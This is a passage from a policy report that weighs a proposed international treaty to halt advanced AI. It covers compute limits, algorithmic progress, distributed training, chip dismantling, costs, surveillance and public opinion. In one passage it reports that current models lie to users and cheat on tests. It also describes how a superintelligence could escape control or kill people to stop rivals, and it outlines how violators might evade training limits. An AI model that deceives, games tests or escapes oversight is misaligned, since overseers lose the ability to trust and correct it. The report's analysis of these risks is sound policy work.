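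MIRI mainly wants a treaty to prevent models more capable than any that exist. If the treaty worked, violators would have no such model to learn from, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast a small cluster could reach new capabilities. They are a better guide to how fast small developers will gain today's best capabilities.

### Would a ban slow algorithmic progress?

Past estimates of how quickly AI's computing needs fall come from a period when the computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth, which a ban would end.

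In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at small scale, while Epoch AI's study implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

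If that pattern continues at larger scales, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explain most of the gains the team could account for. Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas would then be the growing benefit of a few old ones as training runs get larger. However, the team extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from runs that used less than about 10^18.

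A ban could also keep researchers from recognizing good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique introduced in 2019. It made little difference to the small models researchers first tested it on, but became important in large ones.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used results from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. He estimated that training efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019 with the data held constant, or roughly 2.2-fold if better use of data is included. This may be the closest guide to progress under MIRI's agreement, which would allow clusters of 16 H100s without supervision. But the contest models have only about 124 million parameters, and some of the winning techniques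 may not work on larger ones.

Evidence also suggests that a ban would do little to stop discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the hardware needed to invent them. Half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. The paper concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is compatible with the work on scale, since people can invent a technique on a small cluster even if it helps most on a large one.

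A ban on large training runs would also leave developers free to improve AI with better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, more relevant or AI-written training data. His best guess for r is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

AI could speed up the search for better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart expect this work to be among the earlier tasks that AI automates. MIRI's agreement would let existing models keep running, so people could use them for forbidden research unless inspectors monitored how the models were used.

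The table shows how much depends on r. Its last column uses the assumption that a dangerous model would need 10^27 FLOP today.

| Yearly factor r | Source of the figure | Two-year run on 16 H100s, repeated three years later | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | small models with fixed data (Gundlach) | 178 days | 14.7 |
| 3 | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 27 days | 6.3 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.4 days | 3.9 |
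| 10 | Ho's best guess (Epoch AI) | 18 hours | 3.0 |
| 20 | catching up (Scher) | 2 hours | 2.3 |

At the highest rate, the two-year run would take about 20 seconds after five years. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to project the highest estimates very far ahead.

### Training over slow links

A developer could also get around a limit on cluster size by spreading a training run across many small sites. This is impractical with ordinary training, because sending the 16 GB of adjustments in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example takes about two minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. If each step took ten seconds of computing, the chips would spend 93% of their time waiting.

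Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its changes. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, is the best known. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same two-minute delay would take up about 2.5% of the time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, but researchers have found ways to limit this problem.

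The largest published runs of this kind are still small by frontier standards. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines in several countries, using about 6×10^22 FLOP. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that a group trained over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another. Its developers reported using about 1.1 trillion tokens:

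```
6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens  =  4.8×10^23 FLOP
```

That is about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4, but nearly half of MIRI's limit. A secret version would be illegal under MIRI's draft but hard to notice. In the example with 500 steps between exchanges, each site would send about 25 megabits a second on average, roughly as much as a 4K video stream.

Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though he expects skilled cheats might avoid detection. He also suggests limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. In the simplest form of distributed training, every site holds a full copy of the model and its training records, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for about 80 billion parameters. A limit of 320 GB would reduce that to 20 billion. Developers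 could split a model between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange data much more often.

### Longer answers and copied models

A limit on training does not restrict how much computing a finished model uses to answer a question. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that on some difficult science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times as much compute.

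Some of this gain shifts computing from training to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much computing to train and got better results, but it took more computing to run because it wrote much longer answers. If using a model for dangerous work took a great deal of computing, it might require a large cluster that inspectors were already watching. But it might not take much, since Scher cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

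Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can save even more computing. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Aguirre's method of counting FLOP would close this loophole in principle, but inspectors would have to work out where a developer's data came from, which is difficult when millions of people use the same chatbots.

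Distillation can reproduce an existing capability with less computing, but the copy normally does not surpass the model it learned from. Ho makes the same point about estimates of efficiency. This limit helps a ban because, if no one can train a more capable original, distillation can spread the best existing capabilities without adding many new ones.

### Models already released

No hardware ban could reduce AI below the level of open models. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the largest ones take up about one terabyte. Thirteen H100s can hold that in memory, so an owner could run such a model on a cluster too small for MIRI's agreement to cover, and smaller versions run on gaming cards.

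MIRI accepts this because it does not consider today's models catastrophically dangerous. If a developer released a model that was, a limit on training would come too late. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. After such a release, governments would have to control nearly every cluster that could run the model, which he thinks might be impossible.

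Keeping a dangerous model private would help, but other states might not believe its developer's promise to delete it. Training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. The timing of a ban matters as much as its limits, because every more capable model released beforehand permanently raises the minimum capability.

### Lowering the limits

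The obvious response to algorithmic progress is to tighten the limits each year. At r = 3, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three to keep the same capability out of reach. A few months later it would be below the speed of one RTX 5090 gaming card. At r = 1.6, the limit would take nearly eight years to fall that far.

These dates don't predict when a gaming card will become dangerous. MIRI's safety margin could allow inspectors to wait, and a card's small memory would hinder training. But a limit this low would extend the system to households. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

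Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the limit fell, finding hidden chips would become unworkable first, while inspectors could still monitor declared sites and track new chips.

### Limits on research

MIRI's other remedy is to keep r as low as possible by restricting research. Article VIII of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It covers five kinds of work:

- better or more efficient methods for frontier AI
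- training spread over many sites or adapted to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better manufacturing of AI chips and their components
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

The treaty's agency would classify each activity as "Controlled", which governments would monitor, or "Banned". The treaty would ban funding, teaching or publishing such work, and the agency could change the categories as technology developed. The second item would probably cover several projects described earlier, including the software for training on gaming cards and the Puro-2B model.

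Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms, so limiting one leaves the other free to continue. If computing needs kept falling threefold a year, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A single discovery could also bring that point much closer with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut computing needs 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach outside machine learning might need very little computing from the start.

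They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. The inspectors' checks on permitted training runs could also reveal unfamiliar algorithms, which would suggest that someone had broken the rules.

Small experiments would be much harder to police. Eight H100s were enough for half the inventions on Barnett's list, and theoretical work may need only a laptop. Barnett also warns that governments might refuse to open secret military programmes to inspectors. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human experts would achieve far less.

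An imperfect research ban could still be useful. It would drive away investors and prevent conferences and journals from spreading new methods, so each secret group would have to rediscover what the others knew. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today, as in the earlier example, reducing r from 3 to 1.6 would make MIRI's training limit last nearly fifteen years instead of about six. There is no evidence yet on how far a ban would reduce r.

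The restrictions would also affect much work unrelated to superintelligence. A method that cuts the electricity used by a medical AI system may work just as well for a chatbot, and the factories that make AI chips use many of the same processes to make phone chips. Even with MIRI's exceptions for specialised uses, the agency would have to decide thousands of borderline cases. Scientists would have to trust it not to protect favoured companies or suppress work for political reasons.

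Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about them secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this "born secret" rule violated the constitutional right to free speech.

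AI would be a harder case for the government because so much of the field is already public. Universities teach it, and anyone can download the code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged American rules that required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, and in 1996 a federal court held that source code was protected speech. Other countries have different laws, but a treaty would need comparable restrictions in all of them.

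Safety research would be hard to separate from the banned work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, grew partly out of efforts to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Article VIII might forbid a similar discovery as an improvement in capability, even though MIRI wants a halt partly to give safety researchers more time.

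## Would a ban be worth its costs?

A ban would justify enormous costs if it reduced the risk of human extinction by even a few percentage points. But nobody can measure that risk or say how much a ban would reduce it, and a ban could create other dangers. Dismantling chips and factories would give the longest warning if a state abandoned the ban, but it would also sacrifice the most benefits.

### The danger from advanced AI

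The main argument for a ban is that developers do not know how to make a superintelligence safe. A model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters set during training, rather than on code engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those parameters what the model will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to users or cheat on tests despite their developers' efforts. A much more capable system with similar faults might kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. It might do this to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

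Many AI researchers take this danger seriously. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would never accept a 10% risk of a far smaller disaster from a nuclear power station.

The best counterargument is that these figures are opinions about something that has never happened. The other 62% of respondents gave odds below 10%. A ban's value also depends on how much it would lower the risk, since hidden chips and better algorithms would still pose some.

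A rough calculation shows how large the reduction would need to be. Suppose a ban delayed advanced AI by ten years, and that this AI would have prevented a quarter of the roughly 62 million deaths in the world each year:

```
deaths caused by the delay     =  10 × 62 million × 0.25      =  155 million
reduction needed to break even =  155 million ÷ 8.2 billion   =  1.9 percentage points
```

On these assumptions, cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% would just about make up for the delay. Counting future generations strengthens the case for a ban, since extinction would prevent them from existing. Any new danger the ban created would weaken that case.

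The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for decades of very fast growth. They would accept much less risk if extra income mattered less to them as they grew richer, and more if AI also helped people live much longer. Whether a ban is worthwhile therefore depends partly on what people value, even if they agree about the danger.

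### What would the extra time be for?

A halt would give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for one lasting decades. They suggest that governments might keep the restrictions until alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work. Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment, or to decide who should control a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that AI will escape control might still support a halt for those reasons.

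But researchers may learn less if they can study only today's models. Stronger AI could help with alignment research, and some companies hope to automate much of it. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the hardest problems. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has yet automated this research on the scale required.

A long halt would also have to survive changes of government. If it collapsed after five years, the world would have gained five years of safety research, but the AI race might then resume at a faster pace than before.

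### Keep the chips or dismantle them?

MIRI's agreement would leave most AI chips running in monitored data centres, so a government that quit could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Researchers call the time between quitting and a dangerous result the breakout time. The table shows estimates of how long two groups of chips would take to perform 10^27 FLOP, the figure used earlier as an example of a dangerous run. The estimates use the ownership figures given earlier and assume that every chip works on the same run at half its peak 8-bit speed.

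| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned | 1.1 million | 11 days |
| Owned by the five largest American companies | about 14 million | 20 hours |

A real run would take longer because the chips are spread over many sites, some of them abroad. Even at a tenth of this speed, the Chinese-owned chips would finish in three and a half months and the American ones in just over a week. Other governments would notice the inspectors leaving, but they might have only days or weeks to respond.

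Dismantling the chips and factories would remove this shortcut. A state that quit would first have to obtain lithography machines, build factories, train staff and produce memory, then make enough chips to fill a data centre. Scher and colleagues think this might take a decade or more. Other states could see much of the work and intervene before the first training run. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives a similar estimate for copying today's supply chain, but it accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, and is not independent support.

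A breakout time of ten years looks too long if older chip factories survive. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV machines. Suppose a state kept one factory that could process 10,000 A100 wafers a month and got 30 working chips from each. A month's output would have the computing power of about 95,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in roughly four months. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory and packaging, but it would not have to rebuild the whole industry. Ensuring a ten-year breakout time therefore requires shutting down or closely monitoring many factories that make ordinary chips.

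Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, because owners could keep running today's models, which MIRI considers safe enough, and governments would accept the agreement more readily. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It add that the right to make and own AI chips would give states a reason to join. But the notes also acknowledge the risk that a state could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

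Keeping the chips depends on confidence that other states would detect a breakout and stop it in time. The record of export controls is discouraging, since the United States took more than a year after inspecting Megaspeed to restrict the company. Licences that expire quickly could help by making seized chips stop working, if a state with full control of the hardware could not bypass them.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from spring 2026, takes the opposite view. It proposes that governments close the factories that make the most advanced chips, compensate the companies, and buy back existing chips, perhaps at well above market price. The essay predicts that consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. But the same factories make chips for phones and laptops, so a ban would do much less damage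 if it stopped only the production of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging of AI chips.

### Medicine and science

Restrictions on large training runs would spare only some scientific AI. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3×10^21 FLOP to train. MIRI's agreement would let anyone repeat that run without permission. ESM3, a 2024 model that biologists have used to design a new fluorescent protein, took about 1.07×10^24 FLOP, which is just over the agreement's limit, so its developers would have needed an exception.

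Exceptions for specialised models would preserve much of this work, but they would not replace a general system able to help in every science. Nobody knows what such a system would discover, but the loss could be enormous if it found treatments that would otherwise take human researchers decades to develop. New drugs would still need trials and factories. Supporters of a halt reply that it would only delay most of these benefits, whereas extinction would be permanent. However, people who died during the delay would never receive the benefits.

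A ban on chip production would also affect people who only use existing models. As chips wore out, hospitals, companies and chatbot users would have to share a shrinking supply.

### The money at stake

AI chips now support one of the largest investment programmes in the world. Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to late July 2026, an annual rate of about $356 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Much of that pays for data centres, and chips are a large part of their cost.

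A production ban would end most of Nvidia's data-centre sales and leave its suppliers with idle factories. Dismantling existing chips would cost much more. Buying the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, not counting any payment for factories or buildings. The actual cost might be lower, because older chips lose value and newer ones provide more computing per dollar, but a generous buyback would raise it.

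A limit on training would do less damage because companies could keep selling AI services. It would still hurt investors who paid for data centres because they expected much better models. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not estimate those costs.

These figures overstate the loss to society because the engineers, electricity and money could go to other work, but they also leave out any growth that better AI would have produced. Such large sums give companies a strong reason to resist a ban. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites Nvidia's successful lobbying for looser export controls as a small preview of the pressure against destroying data centres. Each year of investment makes a later ban more expensive and adds companies that would fight it.

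### Surveillance and power

thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, accepts that AI might be dangerous but rejects severe controls on computing. He describes himself as an expert on AI workloads who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip exports. His main fear is that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to establish a permanent dictatorship, which might be worse than extinction.

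Supporters of chip controls often compare them to the rules on uranium. thedavidsj objects that inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching the homes that use the electricity. An AI chip may be used to run medical software one hour and to write private letters the next, so controlling its use means learning something about its users. He spent months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous work while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He would still allow some export controls and identity checks on customers.

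Power meters and neutral computers partly address his objection, because they could report a violation without exposing every user's data. But these methods are still at an early stage, and inspectors who could not rely on them would need to see more of that data.

Scott Alexander defends chip regulation in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He compares it to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not created a police state. He guesses that chipmaking would go from an average level of regulation to one of the heaviest of any industry, and that chip prices would rise by a few per cent. He adds that in January 2026 the United States required chipmakers to collect detailed information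 about their customers, with little public protest.

Alexander defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Under Plan A, the United States and China would track AI chips and limit AI progress together, but data centres could keep growing. He concedes that the plan would restrict freedom by banning the training of new models that anyone can download, and possibly by taxing home computers if their production rose sharply.

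His comparison with medicines is reasonable for factories and large data centres. It works less well for MIRI's agreement, because the rules on Xanax don't stop chemists from discussing how it works. Under the agreement, governments would restrict what researchers may publish and teach, and inspectors would approve a developer's code.

Dismantling the chips could reduce this surveillance because inspectors would have fewer chips to monitor. The essay in favour of dismantling proposes monitoring people who had worked in the industry to make sure they don't restart it, but says mass surveillance would not be needed. Police would still have to search for hidden chips, though, and a ban on research would still require watching scientists.

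Scher and colleagues argue that continuing the race could concentrate power far more than a ban would. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To prevent abuse of the agreement, they propose narrow legal powers, international control and public reporting. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would each have a veto, so neither could change the rules alone, but the vetoes would not protect other countries from an arrangement that suited both.

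In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control, and warn that restricting it to a few organisations would create single points of failure. They propose making society more resilient instead, for example by improving the security of important computer systems. Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt that these would be enough, because someone might use AI to design a biological weapon faster than others could prepare a vaccine, or to attack computers before their owners could fix the security flaws.

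### What happens if a ban ends?

A halt could make later progress more sudden, because researchers might resume with more chips and better ideas than they had when the halt began. Forethought examines this problem in Plan A, which would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while the supply of chips kept growing. If the deal then failed, AI systems might start improving AI software, and each improvement could speed up the next, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

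Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. It uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

```
2033:     100 = 10^2    5^2  =   25 times faster    one year becomes 15 days
2040:  10,000 = 10^4    5^4  =  625 times faster    one year becomes 14 hours
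```

These numbers depend heavily on the factor of five, which nobody has tested at such a scale. If chips or experiments limited progress in some other way, the jump would be much smaller. Whatever the exact figure, a larger stock of chips would leave less time to notice a mistake.

Plan A would try to prevent a breakout by letting each side destroy the other's hardware. For instance, American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, so it might prefer to join the race. A government that deliberated for even a few days might also act too late.

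Forethought leans towards pausing hardware first and allowing software to improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safe, but would find it very hard to destroy expensive data centres once they existed. This supports stopping production early, though for a different reason from MIRI's. One drawback is that larger models may be easier to make safe, because developers can let them reason in readable words instead of relying on more efficient methods that nobody understands. Another is that software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

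Unused discoveries could cause a jump even without new chips. If researchers kept finding methods that cut computing needs threefold a year, ten years of unused methods would multiply the effect of each chip by 3^10, or about 59,000. If the methods cut needs 1.6-fold a year, the multiplier would be about 110. MIRI's restrictions on research would reduce this build-up, which is one of the stronger arguments for them. Ending the ban gradually would also help, but a government that had just quit the ban would have no reason to follow the timetable.

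### The advantage to a cheat

If most states obeyed a ban, successful cheating would become more valuable. Today 5,000 H100s are about 0.025% of the world's AI computing power, but they would be nearly all of it if every other AI chip disappeared. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a ban does not make 5,000 hidden chips more dangerous. That is correct for the risk of an AI escaping everyone's control, but the risk of one state dominating the others also depends on that state's share of computing power. A nearly complete ban could give a state that cheated a lead that nobody else had the hardware to challenge.

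A related objection from Forethought is that Plan A would bring China closer to the United States in both chips and algorithms, so if the deal failed, China might win the race that followed and gain lasting control over the world. This objection will not appeal to the Chinese government, which has the same reason to fear an American victory. Preserving the American lead would make an agreement easier to pass in Washington but harder for China to accept.

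### Comparing the options

The table separates measures that most real proposals combine. It assumes that governments would enforce each of them reasonably well.

| Option | What the world would give up | What risk would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle chips and factories | most AI services, the money invested in them and possibly many ordinary chips | hidden chips, surviving older factories and AI on home computers |
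| Ban production of AI chips | new chip sales and, as chips wear out, much of today's AI service | a state could seize existing chips and start training |
| Supervise ownership | some privacy and commercial secrecy, plus the cost of inspections | a state could seize a growing stock, or inspectors could abuse their power |
| Limit training | more capable general models and some scientific ones | better algorithms could make the limit too loose, and nobody could check it without supervising chips |
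| No hardware limit | nothing directly | a dangerous AI, or one company or state with overwhelming power |

Limiting AI training and supervising the chips would keep most of today's benefits while addressing the main danger. This makes sense for people who trust governments to react within days when a state breaks away from the agreement. People without that trust should prefer to stop production before the stock of chips grows much larger. Dismantling existing chips would appeal only to people who think the risk is very high and that monitoring will fail. For those who think the risk is tiny, even supervision may not be worthwhile.

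### What do people want?

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but few seem to want it stopped. In September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were concerned about the pace.

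Another September poll, from Reuters and Ipsos, found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% considered safe and responsible development more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% put staying ahead first. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it.

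Support for a pause was high even before this year's warnings from AI companies. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked 1,509 adults in summer 2025 about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". Of these, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. The question attributed the proposal to "some experts" and mentioned no costs, which may have increased support.

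People have also begun to object to the hardware, though often for local reasons such as noise. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll also found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

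These answers give American politicians room to support slower development. They are weaker evidence of support for a worldwide chip ban, because respondents were not asked whether they would accept worse AI services, lost investments or foreign inspectors in return. They also come from only one of the countries that would have to agree to a ban.
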